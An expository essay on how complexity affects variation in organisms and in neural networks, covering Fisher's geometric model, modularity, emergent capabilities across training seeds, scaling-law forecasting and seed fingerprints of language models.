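In Fisher's argument, a mutation of size r changes an organism by the same distance however many traits it has, but the change is less likely to be an improvement in a complex organism. The argument therefore doesn't imply that complex organisms vary less. Complexity has little effect on the probability of improvement, P, when mutations are very small, because P approaches one half as r approaches zero.

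Later theorists have found a "cost of complexity", meaning that complex organisms adapt more slowly, but the result depends on the environment. Complex organisms take smaller steps towards the optimum, the best combination of traits, when it stays still, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that they take larger steps when it keeps moving.

*Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* found that mutations were more often beneficial in larger robots, the opposite of what Fisher would predict. The correlation of 0.35 is modest, with size accounting for only about 12% of the variation, but it shows that adding parts doesn't always make improvement harder.

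### How the parts are organised

Fisher assumed that every mutation can affect every trait. Wagner and Altenberg think the crucial question is which traits change together. In a modular organism, pleiotropy (a gene's effect on several traits) falls mostly within groups of traits that serve the same function, so a mutation can alter the eyes without altering the legs. Wagner and Altenberg expect this to make useful change easier, because improving one function interferes less with the others.

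Some of the evidence comes from computer programs. In 1959, Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by randomly changing their code and selecting the better ones. The changes effectively randomised what the programs did, and the programs didn't improve. In 1992, John Koza succeeded by representing programs as trees and exchanging whole branches between them. The main difference between the two attempts was how a random change to the code affected a program's behaviour, not how many parts the program had.

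Fisher's formula also shows that modularity can make helpful mutations rarer. Suppose an organism's 100 traits form 25 modules of four, and only one module is away from its best point. If every mutation affects all 100 traits, 16% of mutations help. If each mutation affects a single module, 42% of those that affect the faulty module help, but only one in 25 affects it, and mutations to the other modules can only do harm. The overall share of helpful mutations falls to about 1.7%, although each one reduces the squared distance to the best point by about seven times as much on average.

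Real mutations seem to affect fairly few traits. Jones (2010), in a news report for the science magazine *BlueSci*, describes an analysis of mutations in yeast, nematode worms and mice. Most affected only a small fraction of the traits, but those that affected more traits also had stronger effects on each one. The results were consistent with Fisher's claim that helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms. The analysis also found that the greater benefits of these mutations can make up for their rarity, so that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest.

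In *Developmental Structuring of Phenotypic Variation*, Hordijk and Altenberg compared modular and integrated systems with the same number of parts. Their model of development was a cellular automaton, a row of 100 cells that are each black or white. Each cell repeatedly updates its colour using a rule based on its own colour and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. Hordijk and Altenberg simulated the evolution of these rules, favouring ones that made the whole row flash black and white in unison from any starting pattern.

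Evolution regularly found two solutions, one modular and one integrated. Only the modular solution became simpler and more resistant to mutations as it evolved. This is only one highly simplified model, but since both solutions used the same number of cells, the difference can't be due to one having more parts.

### What integration does to variation

Integration can increase one kind of variation while reducing another. Suppose a population has ten traits, each with a variance of 1. Individuals can differ in ten separate ways if the traits are independent, but in effectively fewer if the traits tend to rise and fall together.

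To count them, statisticians look for ten mixtures of the traits that are uncorrelated with one another. The variance along each is an eigenvalue, λ, of the correlation matrix, which is the table of correlations between every pair of traits. The effective number of independent directions is

(Σλ)²/Σλ².

For ten independent traits, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number is 10²/10 = 10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5. They still add up to 10, but their squares add up to 5.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 32.5, so the effective number is 100/32.5, or about 3.1.

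Meanwhile, the sum of the ten traits varies much more than it did when the traits were independent. Its variance is the ten individual variances plus a covariance of 0.5 for each of the 90 ordered pairs, or 10 + 45 = 55. For the independent traits, the covariances were zero, so the variance of the sum was 10.

| Correlation between traits | Effective number of directions | Variance of the sum | Expected squared difference between two traits |
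|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 55 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 91 | 0.2 |

If the traits were the sizes of ten body parts, individuals in an integrated population would differ more in overall size and less in their proportions. The last column also shows how integration counteracts the drift that McShea and Brandon describe. If the random changes to two parts have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared difference between the parts after t steps is 2σ²t(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ²t.

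*The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* makes the related argument that an organism is less complex if its mutations have strongly correlated effects, because it can explore only a fraction of the possible combinations of traits. Integration can be useful, though, when several parts have to match. A finch with a larger upper beak also needs a larger lower beak and suitable bones and muscles. Gerhart and Kirschner suggest that if the finch's development coordinates these changes, beaks can evolve in fewer, larger steps.

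Correlations between traits also reduce the number of dimensions that matter in Fisher's argument. Researchers have tried to estimate that number from the effects of mutations on fitness. *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* cites estimates of 0.21 dimensions for the bacterium *E. coli*, one to two for yeast, and two to three for fruit flies and nematodes. A fly has far more than three traits, so the estimates would imply that its traits are very strongly correlated.

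The paper gives good reasons to doubt these numbers. Mutation-accumulation experiments differ between species, and fitness is hard to measure. For one virus, two methods gave average mutation effects of 0.2% and 14%. The estimates also exclude mutations that have no effect on fitness.

### Mutant flies and simulated embryos

*Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution* (Fleming and McShea, 2013) tested the zero-force law on fruit flies. Laboratory flies have plenty of food and no predators, so selection against unusual bodies is weak. Fleming and McShea examined descriptions of 1,955 mutants and compared the 916 usable ones with a normal fly. If one of a mutant's two wings was crumpled, for example, they counted a gain in complexity, because the fly now had two types of wing. If both wings were altered in the same way, they counted no change.

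They also classified mutants by how strongly development constrained the mutation's effect. The table gives the number of part types that mutants gained and lost. "Large parts" are structures such as wings and legs, and "small parts" are structures within them, such as leg segments and bristles.

| Mutants | Large parts, gained | Large parts, lost | Small parts, gained | Small parts, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
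| All 916 | 144 | 24 | 119 | 55 |
| Strongly constrained (447) | 13 | 12 | 35 | 26 |
| Weakly constrained (323) | 114 | 12 | 54 | 18 |

Gains clearly outnumbered losses overall, but among strongly constrained mutants the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the law's prediction that parts diverge unless something prevents it.

This was an easy test of the law, however. A fly's two wings start out nearly identical, so almost any change that affects them differently will make them less alike. Fleming and McShea also classified a mutant as weakly constrained if the mutation had variable effects, as when a fly's bristles bend in different ways. Since they counted differently bent bristles as different types of part, their comparison between constrained and unconstrained mutants is partly circular. And the catalogue described separate mutants, not families of flies that had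 accumulated mutations over many generations.

According to Freethought Blogs' *the origins of complexity* (2014), a critic named Erwin objected that Fleming and McShea's study included only adult flies. Mutants that lost important parts may have died before reaching adulthood, which would make gains look more common than they are. Fleming and McShea had acknowledged this possibility but said there was too little evidence to settle it and assumed there was no such bias.

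Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can inspect every outcome. Hagolani, Zimm and colleagues (2021), in *On the evolution and development of morphological complexity*, used EmbryoMaker, a program that simulates how cells divide, stick together, push on one another and exchange signals. They connected genes and cell behaviours at random to create a huge number of developmental networks, simulated the body each one produced, and then mutated the networks. They called a body complex if a cell's position was hard to predict from the positions of its neighbours. By this measure, a crumpled sheet is more complex than a flat one.

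Networks that built complex bodies were rarer than those that built simple ones, and they needed more precise settings. Random disturbances during development also had a larger effect on complex bodies. Mutations tended to make these bodies simpler, and small genetic changes could have relatively large effects on them. Hagolani and colleagues conclude that when complexity evolves, it does so more and more slowly.

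This result may not contradict the results for flies, although it seems to, because the two studies measured complexity differently. The fly study counted the types of part, while the simulation study measured the irregularity of the whole body. A mutation also differs from an accident to a picket, because it alters the process that builds the parts, and its effects on different parts may not be independent.

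Hagolani adds in his doctoral thesis, *On the Origins and Evolution of Morphological Complexity* (2021), that complex bodies have more varied offspring than simple ones for the same amount of genetic variation. Greater complexity also made further increases in complexity less likely. He also found that complex bodies did not require complex gene networks, so the number of interacting genes was a poor guide to the complexity of the body. Signals between cells made development more robust by dividing the embryo into regions that used different genes, which suggests that modularity can offset some of the fragility of complex bodies.

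### What "grows" can mean

Adding parts can increase variation by one measure and reduce it by another. Suppose again that every trait has a variance of 1, and compare a system of ten traits with one of 100:

| | 10 independent | 100 independent | 10 with correlation 0.5 | 100 with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of directions | 10 | 100 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Variance of the sum | 10 | 100 | 55 | 5,050 |
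| Variance of the average | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

When traits vary independently, adding more of them gives a system more ways to differ but makes its average more predictable, because the differences cancel out. When traits are correlated, adding more has little effect on either. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of directions of variation never exceeds 4, however many traits there are. Whether a larger neural network is more variable may therefore depend on how strongly its abilities are correlated and on whether one measures its average score or its individual abilities.

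These numbers measure variation in existing traits, such as leg length, rather than novelty, such as a new kind of limb. But ordinary variation can provide the material for novelty. Fleming and McShea point out that some owls have asymmetrical ears, which let them judge the height of a sound's source. Such an asymmetry could begin as an accident, like a mutant fly's mismatched wings, and lead to a new ability if selection preserves it.

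Integration can then make the change hard to reverse. Fleming and McShea describe a ring of six protein units in fungi, which originally had five units of type A and one of type B. A copy of the gene for A drifted until it produced a third type, C, that fitted between A and B. The ring still worked, but A no longer needed to attach to one side of B. Further mutations destroyed its ability to do so, and fungi now need all three types to form a working ring.

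*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes this kind of process, called constructive neutral evolution, as one of several competing explanations for the growth of complexity. Biologists have not agreed on how important each is.

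## Model size, chance and the prediction of capabilities

Making a neural network larger can reduce one kind of variation between training runs and increase another, much as adding parts can in organisms. Average loss barely differs between runs, and repeated runs of larger models become alike sooner than those of smaller ones. But some runs may produce models with a capability that others lack, and this difference can be greater at an intermediate size than at a very small or very large one. That makes it hard to predict what a single large model will be able to do.

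### The dispute over sudden capabilities

Developers can use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller models. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the number of weights, the amount of data or the total computation, and loss falls smoothly as these increase. On some tests, however, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then scores rise abruptly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent.

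*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two sides in the dispute over what causes the jumps in models' abilities. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that models gain some abilities only when they reach a particular scale. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps are a "mirage" created by the way researchers score answers.

Scoring can make a model's steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a test asks for a 40-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time has a 1.5% chance of a fully correct answer (0.9⁴⁰). At 95% per digit the chance is 13%, and at 99% it is 67%.

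Delphi, an open series of language models built to study scaling, is a real example. According to the notes for one of these models, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the computation used in a training run is often measured in total FLOPs.) Below that level, the probabilities the models give to correct answers still improve smoothly.

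A better measure doesn't remove every jump, though. Even by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. Zhao and colleagues think both sides have overlooked chance, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. If some runs of a given size learn a skill and others don't, a curve through single runs can jump even when the odds of learning the skill have barely changed.

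### Hundreds of runs at each size

To see the full range of outcomes, Zhao and colleagues chose several model sizes and trained 200 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at each size. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper, and markers in the text showed which digits belonged together.

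A transformer's depth is its number of layers. In these networks, width depended on the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. One series of networks had six layers and one to 12 heads per layer. The other had one to 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

In both series, every network of the smallest size failed on the longer numbers. The runs then split abruptly into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster at two heads per layer in the first series and at three layers in the second, although the paper's appendix also lists two-layer networks among the most clearly divided. As the networks grew further, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. The most common score jumped only at a size well above the one where successes first appeared.

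Someone who trained one network of each size would probably see that later jump and might conclude that smaller networks could not learn the task. Zhao and colleagues instead treat the size at which the clusters appear as the minimum the task requires. Their results therefore support the claim that some abilities need a certain scale, but that scale can be smaller than it appears from single runs.

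Zhao and colleagues also plotted score against size for networks that shared a seed. Some curves jumped, while others rose almost steadily. But the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. With hundreds of curves to choose from, they were bound to find some striking examples, so the spread of scores at each size is better evidence.

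Larger networks were not always more reliable. In another task, Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks of each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. As width increased, the average score first fell and then rose. Among the networks that succeeded, scores kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share succeeded. All the one-layer networks failed on the longer sequences, whatever their width, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

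An answer on the addition test counts only if every digit is correct, so the scoring might have produced the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the same networks by taking the highest loss on any digit of each answer and averaging it over the test sums. This measure changes gradually as a network's probabilities change, but the runs still formed two clusters.

They used the highest loss because an average over digits can hide a failure. If a network gives 39 of the 40 correct digits a probability of 99% and the other a probability of 1%, its average loss is only about 0.12, while its highest loss is 4.6. A network that gave every correct digit a probability of 88% would have about the same average loss without such a failure.

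This means that real differences between runs can also produce jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could still hold for tests on which a continuous measure removes the jump.

### The same pattern in language models

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train hundreds of large language models, so they imitated separate runs using Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They used 80 seeds to randomize the weights in a model's last attention layer and output layer, then trained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and guessing earns 25%.

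| Model size | Exam questions in the training data | MMLU scores across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights | More than 20% | All around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | All around 25% or higher |

More data therefore had much the same effect as a larger model. The two clusters at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster.

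A score near 0% means a model failed to answer in the required format, since even choosing letters at random would score 25%. So the runs differed mainly in whether they learned how to take a multiple-choice test, rather than in the knowledge the exam is meant to measure.

The comparison between the two model sizes is weaker evidence. The larger model made five passes through its training data and the smaller one only two, which could explain part of the difference. The paper also reports 80 seeds for the larger model in the main text but 20 in the appendix. All versions of a model started with mostly the same pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much separately pretrained models would vary.

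In a third experiment, in which networks learned to turn English statements into questions, larger networks varied more than smaller ones. For "The dog that is barking can swim", the correct question is "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, and the test used only sentences for which the two rules give different questions.

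Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks for each setup. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks had learned to apply a rule reliably, but not all the same one. As with the two clusters of BERT models, the difference would not show up on ordinary test questions.

Zhao and colleagues could make networks more likely to learn the correct rule by adding sentences whose structure favours it. But some networks still learned the simple rule even when all the added sentences were of this kind.

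### Why variation can rise and then fall

Suppose every run either learns a skill and scores 90% on a test, or fails to learn it and scores 0%. If success has probability p and counts as 1, and failure counts as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The standard deviation of the test scores is 90 × √(p(1 − p)) points.

| Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Standard deviation |
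|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| 40% | 36 | 0 | 44 |
| 60% | 54 | 90 | 44 |
| 90% | 81 | 90 | 27 |
| 99% | 89.1 | 90 | 9 |

If larger models succeed more often, variation between runs rises with size until about half the runs succeed, then falls. The table also shows how a gradual change can look sudden. When the success rate goes from 40% to 60%, the average score rises by 18 points, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90.

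The number of parts that a skill requires also matters, because when there are many, a modest increase in the probability of learning each one can greatly increase the share of runs that have the skill. If a skill needs eight parts and a run learns each one independently with probability 0.9, 43% of runs will have all eight (0.9⁸). If the probability for each part rises to 0.99, 92% of runs will.

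When each part has a probability of 0.9, its variance is only 0.09, while the variance of the whole skill is about 0.245. The skill is much harder to predict than any one part because it needs several of them. The variance falls again when a skill needs many parts. A skill that needed 50 such parts would appear in only about 0.5% of runs, so nearly all models would lack it.

These figures hold only if a run learns each part independently of the others. If a run always learned either all eight parts or none, the skill would appear in 90% of runs and its variance would fall back to 0.09. Parts that tend to develop together, like the integrated traits of an organism, can therefore make a complicated skill more predictable. Whether complicated systems vary more depends on how many parts a skill needs, how reliably training produces each one, and whether the parts tend to be learned together.

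A model's average score can be predictable even when its individual skills aren't. If each training run has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 100 skills, the number learned will have a standard deviation of 5, so most runs will learn between 40 and 60. Yet any two runs will differ on 50 of the skills on average, because for each skill there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two has learned it.

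Tests of real models give some support to this distinction. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their standard model, which has 3 billion weights, with three different seeds, and its average scores over ten benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Allen-Zhu trained smaller models with eight seeds, and their scores differed by as much as 9 points on a single benchmark. Eight seeds would show a wider range than three even if the models were equally variable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

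### What changes when a model gains a skill

The probability of success describes the pattern across runs but doesn't explain why one run succeeds and another fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on attention heads.

For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. If sᵢⱼ is the weight for token j when the head processes token i, and vⱼ is the information available from token j, the head's output is

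Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ.

The weights sᵢⱼ form the head's attention pattern. Unlike the network's trained weights, they change with every text.

To continue "7 3 9 7 3", for example, a model has to find the earlier 3 and copy the number that followed it. One attention head can give most of its weight to the preceding token, which adds to the 9's representation the information that it came after a 3. Another head can then match the final 3 to that 9 and copy it. Neither head can solve the task alone, so learning just one of them does little to reduce the loss.

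Baherwani and colleagues studied the fifty Pythia runs described earlier, ten at each of five sizes. In their main task, a string appeared twice, with its last number missing the second time. They counted a model as having the skill if it gave the missing number the highest probability of any token, and they looked for the first checkpoint in each run that did so.

Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but at 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs did. The skill appeared at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models. In the runs that were followed closely, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. Because this probability is continuous, a threshold in the scoring can't explain the jump.

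To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took one head's attention pattern from the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted it into the previous checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. After testing every head separately, they inserted the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together, which recovered most of the improvement. Inserting fewer patterns helped less, so the skill depended on several heads.

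The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information, but its heads weren't yet supplying it. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the experiment changed the attention patterns directly. Still, the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so a much earlier checkpoint might not be able to use the same patterns. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, and all the models had fewer than a billion weights.

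They obtained similar results when models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people received something. Models with around 124 million weights often lacked the last of these skills. Within a single training run, a model could also learn to solve different examples of the same task at different times. Baherwani and colleagues compared the most important heads for pairs of examples and found that, on average, 23% of the heads in either set were in both. This is well above the 5% expected by chance, but the limited overlap suggests that a model may not acquire "the skill of repetition" all at once.

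### Searching for the right pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task that had one. The input was a row of 16 zeros and ones, and each of the 16 outputs was 1 if three particular inputs added up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16. Because the third input can always change the result, knowing the other two gives no information about the output, and a network can't improve its prediction by finding the inputs one at a time.

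The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time a network learned another output. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues altered the attention scores to favour the correct inputs, the loss fell smoothly and almost immediately. Finding the correct inputs was therefore much harder for the networks than doing the arithmetic.

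Hacohen and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, learned to recognise images in a similar order regardless of seed. One likely reason is that the 16 outputs are about equally hard, whereas some photographs are much easier than others. If so, chance should have more influence on the order in which a model learns skills of similar difficulty than on whether it learns easy skills before hard ones.

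More heads helped the networks learn. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so adding heads makes a discovery more likely. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern, eight heads would find it in 34% of runs and 32 heads in 81%. This could explain why larger language models acquire some skills more reliably. However, one-layer networks solved the task, while networks with eight or 12 layers did not solve it within 10,000 steps. Increasing a network's size can thus raise or lower its chance of success, depending on what the developer adds.

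Average loss can fall smoothly even when a model makes these discoveries suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues favour Michaud and colleagues' explanation, in which a language model learns a very large number of separate skills. Each skill appears abruptly, but at a different time, so together they produce a smooth curve.

### Late learners and lasting differences

If a skill appears at a random time, a run may lack it only because training stopped too soon. In the simplest case, a run without the skill has the same small chance of acquiring it at every step. The share of runs that have it after t steps is then

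1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average waiting time. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps. With an average wait of 100,000 steps, 76% of runs would have the skill by the end. With an average wait of 30,000 steps, 99% would. Faster learning in larger models could therefore make runs more alike, and so could training smaller models for longer.

More training would not necessarily close every gap. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks until they had learned the training data, and the two clusters remained. The grammar networks trained for 600,000 steps, but their training questions fitted both rules and so could not correct a network that had learned the wrong one. A researcher would have to keep training the failed runs to find out which would succeed later and which had settled on a different solution.

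Earlier training can also change when a skill appears. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights, using four seeds, and found that brief training on strings of brackets tended to make repetition appear earlier but didn't consistently help with numbered lists. Four seeds are very few when the timing varies so much, but the result fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that training on brackets first improves a model's ability to repeat earlier words.

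### Forecasting averages from small models

Average loss is the easiest thing to forecast, partly because, as Kim and colleagues found, it varies little between seeds. Before training Delphi's largest model, Marin registered a prediction of its final loss based on runs that used 300 times less computation. The prediction was within 0.2% of the result.

Researchers disagree about whether test scores are predictable too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that when a capability emerges at some scale, the formula that describes smaller models stops applying. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, however, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) find that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy if the number of training tokens per weight stays the same. According to Ai2, the Allen Institute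 for AI, small models are a better guide to large ones on benchmarks where real differences between models are large compared with the noise.

Models that score near zero provide little information for a forecast. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving each model part of the solution and measuring how much help it needs. In its simplest form, their formula for accuracy is

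σ(aC + bH + c), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the number of FLOPs, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The full version also allows for a minimum score above 0% and a maximum below 100%.

In an invented example with a = 2, b = 4 and c = −46, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would score 0.2% without help and 50% with H = 1.5. A model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would score 50% without help. So 1.5 units of help would have the same effect as a thousandfold increase in computation, and researchers could estimate this equivalence from small models alone.

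In one version of the method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences every token the tested model writes. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to estimate how well a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their estimate was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave an estimate 13 points too low.

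The accuracy of these forecasts depended on repeating runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues used three seeds at every level of computation up to 10²² FLOPs and fitted their formula to the average of the three. The average error over nine forecasts from different sets of models was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 with only one seed at each level. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) had already found that, because results vary between seeds, several small models can be more useful for forecasting than one larger model.

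These repeated runs are far larger than Pythia's. At 10²² FLOPs, a Delphi model has 9.7 billion weights and has trained on 160 billion tokens, according to the demonstration page *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*. Marin's notes mention several seeds at 10²³ FLOPs, but van Adrichem and colleagues had only one run at that level to check their forecast against, so they could not test how much outcomes vary at that size.

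Averaging scores over a few seeds works less well when the scores form two clusters. If 30% of runs score 90 and the rest score 0, the true average is 27, a score that no run achieves. The average of three runs would be 0 in 34% of cases, 30 in 44%, 60 in 19% and 90 in 3%.

### Forecasting a run from its own past

Researchers can also use the early part of a training run to predict the rest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to do this on checkpoints from many open models. Given a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of scaling law.

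*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures progress that test scores don't show. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step in an expert's solution. The paper uses several measures of this, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top guesses, and gives more weight to the most informative tokens. These measures forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods.

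Both methods predict accuracy averaged over many questions. Predicting which seed will acquire a particular skill may be much harder. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues followed, the probability of the correct answer showed almost no sign of a jump before it happened. Even for overall scores, van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict how a run would compare with others of the same size until late in training.

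### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A developer who can't predict the outcome of a single run can still try to forecast how often each outcome will occur. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting separately the probability that a run learns a skill and how well a successful run will perform. A single average mixes the two. On the counting task, for example, the average did not show that successful networks kept improving while successes became rarer.

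Some researchers already forecast the upper end of a distribution of scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing evaluation results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the highest scores that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of computation. But the models differ in their training recipes, so the estimates show what a good recipe can achieve and don't measure how much repeated runs of one recipe will vary.

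It takes many runs to estimate how often a single recipe succeeds. If 30% of runs learn a skill, the chance that five runs all fail is 17% (0.7⁵). A developer would need nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 59 runs if only 5% of them learned the skill. Five failures in a row are weak evidence that a model of that size can't do something, because they would happen about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were 45%.

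This is a particular problem for forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If a developer tests a few small models and finds nothing, those models may have lacked the capability by chance, and a larger model may be more likely to acquire it. Once the larger model exists, testers can examine it directly without knowing how likely it was to acquire the capability. But their results apply only to that run, so a new run of the same recipe would need its own tests.

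## What makes a trained model an individual

If every new run of a training recipe needs its own tests, each trained model is in some sense an individual. This can mean three things. A model may have a unique history, because no other model went through the same sequence of training steps. It may have a detectable signature, a trace in its weights or outputs that reveals where it came from. Or it may have a pattern of behaviour that sets it apart from similar models.

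A unique history is the easiest criterion to establish, since any two runs with different seeds have different histories. Distinct behaviour is the most demanding criterion. A model that behaves distinctly always has a signature, because someone could recognise it by its behaviour, but a signature may be too faint for a user to notice.

### Identical mice in one enclosure

Biologists have studied how animals with the same genes become different. In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) followed 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure. According to National Geographic, the mice were all female and lived there for three months, on five levels full of tubes, nesting boxes and toys. Antennas tracked a radio tag in each mouse's neck. The researchers used the tracks to calculate "roaming entropy", which is low for a mouse that stays in one place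 and high for one that spreads its time over the whole enclosure.

As the mice aged, they differed more and more from one another in how they explored. Mice that covered more ground tended to grow more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that roaming explained 20% of the variation in new cells. It leaves open how far the new cells caused the mice to diverge.

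The mice had the same genes and enclosure but different experiences, because what a mouse encounters depends partly on what it does. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that a feedback loop between behaviour and the brain magnifies small initial differences. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later experiment with 38 mice, in which differences in roaming again grew over 12 weeks.

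As with the rats described earlier, the closest parallel in AI is reinforcement learning, where a model helps produce its own training data.

*Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, a study of 18 identical mice, treats consistency over time as the defining feature of individuality. A similar requirement makes sense for language models, whose output is usually partly random. One model can give two answers to the same question, so a single difference between two models proves little. Their behaviour is distinct only if their answers differ from each other more than each model's own answers vary when the question is repeated.

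### A trace of the starting weights

Mehrer and colleagues (2020) found that networks that differed only in their random seed developed different internal representations. These differences alone don't show which seed a network came from, but *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that a test can identify the seed even after training.

Researchers gave untrained language models 10,000 random sequences of tokens. In one model, about 20% of the tokens accounted for the top prediction on 80% of the sequences. Which tokens a model predicted most often depended on its seed.

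Training overwrites most of these preferences. Tong and colleagues took tokens that the untrained model strongly favoured or avoided, and checked whether the random sequences that made each token more likely before training still did so afterwards. The average rank correlation was about 0.006, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On Kendall's tau, the measure used in their detection test, 0.006 means that the untrained and trained models put a random pair of sequences in the same order 50.3% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance.

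A test can detect such a faint trace by pooling many comparisons. With 10,000 sequences, chance typically gives one token a correlation of about 0.007 in either direction, so 0.006 would not stand out. Averaging over 100 independent tokens lowers the typical chance value to 0.0007, which makes an average of 0.006 very unlikely to be luck.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on the same text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Their test matched every trained model to its own starting weights (p < 0.01) and never to those from a different seed. They then trained one model further on computer code, and the test still linked it to its earlier version. All four older methods they tried failed on this case.

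The test also identified descendants of Llama-2-7B, including one trained on another 500 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about seeds, because the test compared them with the finished Llama model, and they had inherited everything it had learned. The seed experiments also used only 10 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than Olmo 3's pretraining. In the version published in 2026, Tong and colleagues report that the method also works after prolonged training, and describe the biases as "weak in magnitude". *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses the same preferences as fingerprints, under the same name, so it looks more like a continuation of this work than an independent replication.

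SeedPrints therefore provides good evidence of a signature but no evidence of distinct behaviour. It is also compatible with Das and colleagues' finding that common training methods largely erase the effect of the starting weights' scale on accuracy, since a trace this faint need not affect accuracy.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a passage when the models' training differed only in the seed. They describe the differences in the models' text as subtle statistical patterns that build up during training. These patterns are closer to distinct behaviour than responses to random tokens are, though a reader might never notice them.

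### How a trait passes through unrelated data

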